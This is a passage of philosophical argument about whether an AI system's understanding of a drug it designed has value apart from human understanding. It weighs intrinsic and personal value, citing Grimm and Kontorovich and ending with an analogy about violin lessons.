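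We can test this by comparing two futures in which no human understands the heart drug. In one, the AI system that designed it understands it fully. In the other, a computer found the drug by blind trial and error, much as natural selection produced the eye, and nothing understands it. People are equally well off in both. Anyone who thinks the first future is better must think an AI system's understanding has some value even when it doesn't benefit people.

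Who must understand depends on why understanding is valuable. If a mind that mirrors the world is good in itself, as Grimm suggests it might be, then that mind could be an AI system's. If understanding is valuable because it exercises human reason or satisfies a person's curiosity, the system's understanding is no substitute. Kontorovich thinks a huge store of proofs that existed only in data centres would be worthless, and he asks who would pay the electricity bill. But people might refuse to pay for something good in itself if it did nothing for them.

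If an AI system's understanding counts, it is hard to believe that every mind that understands the drug adds the same value, because running a million copies of the system would then do more good than teaching a thousand students. It is more plausible that what matters is for at least one mind, human or not, to understand the drug. But in that case, once an AI system understood it, a human who came to understand it too would add very little value.

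The main remaining reason to want people to understand the drug would be *v*, the value of understanding to each person who has it. An AI system can't provide that value by understanding the drug for them. Similarly, parents would not cancel their daughter's violin lessons because the neighbour's son already plays well.
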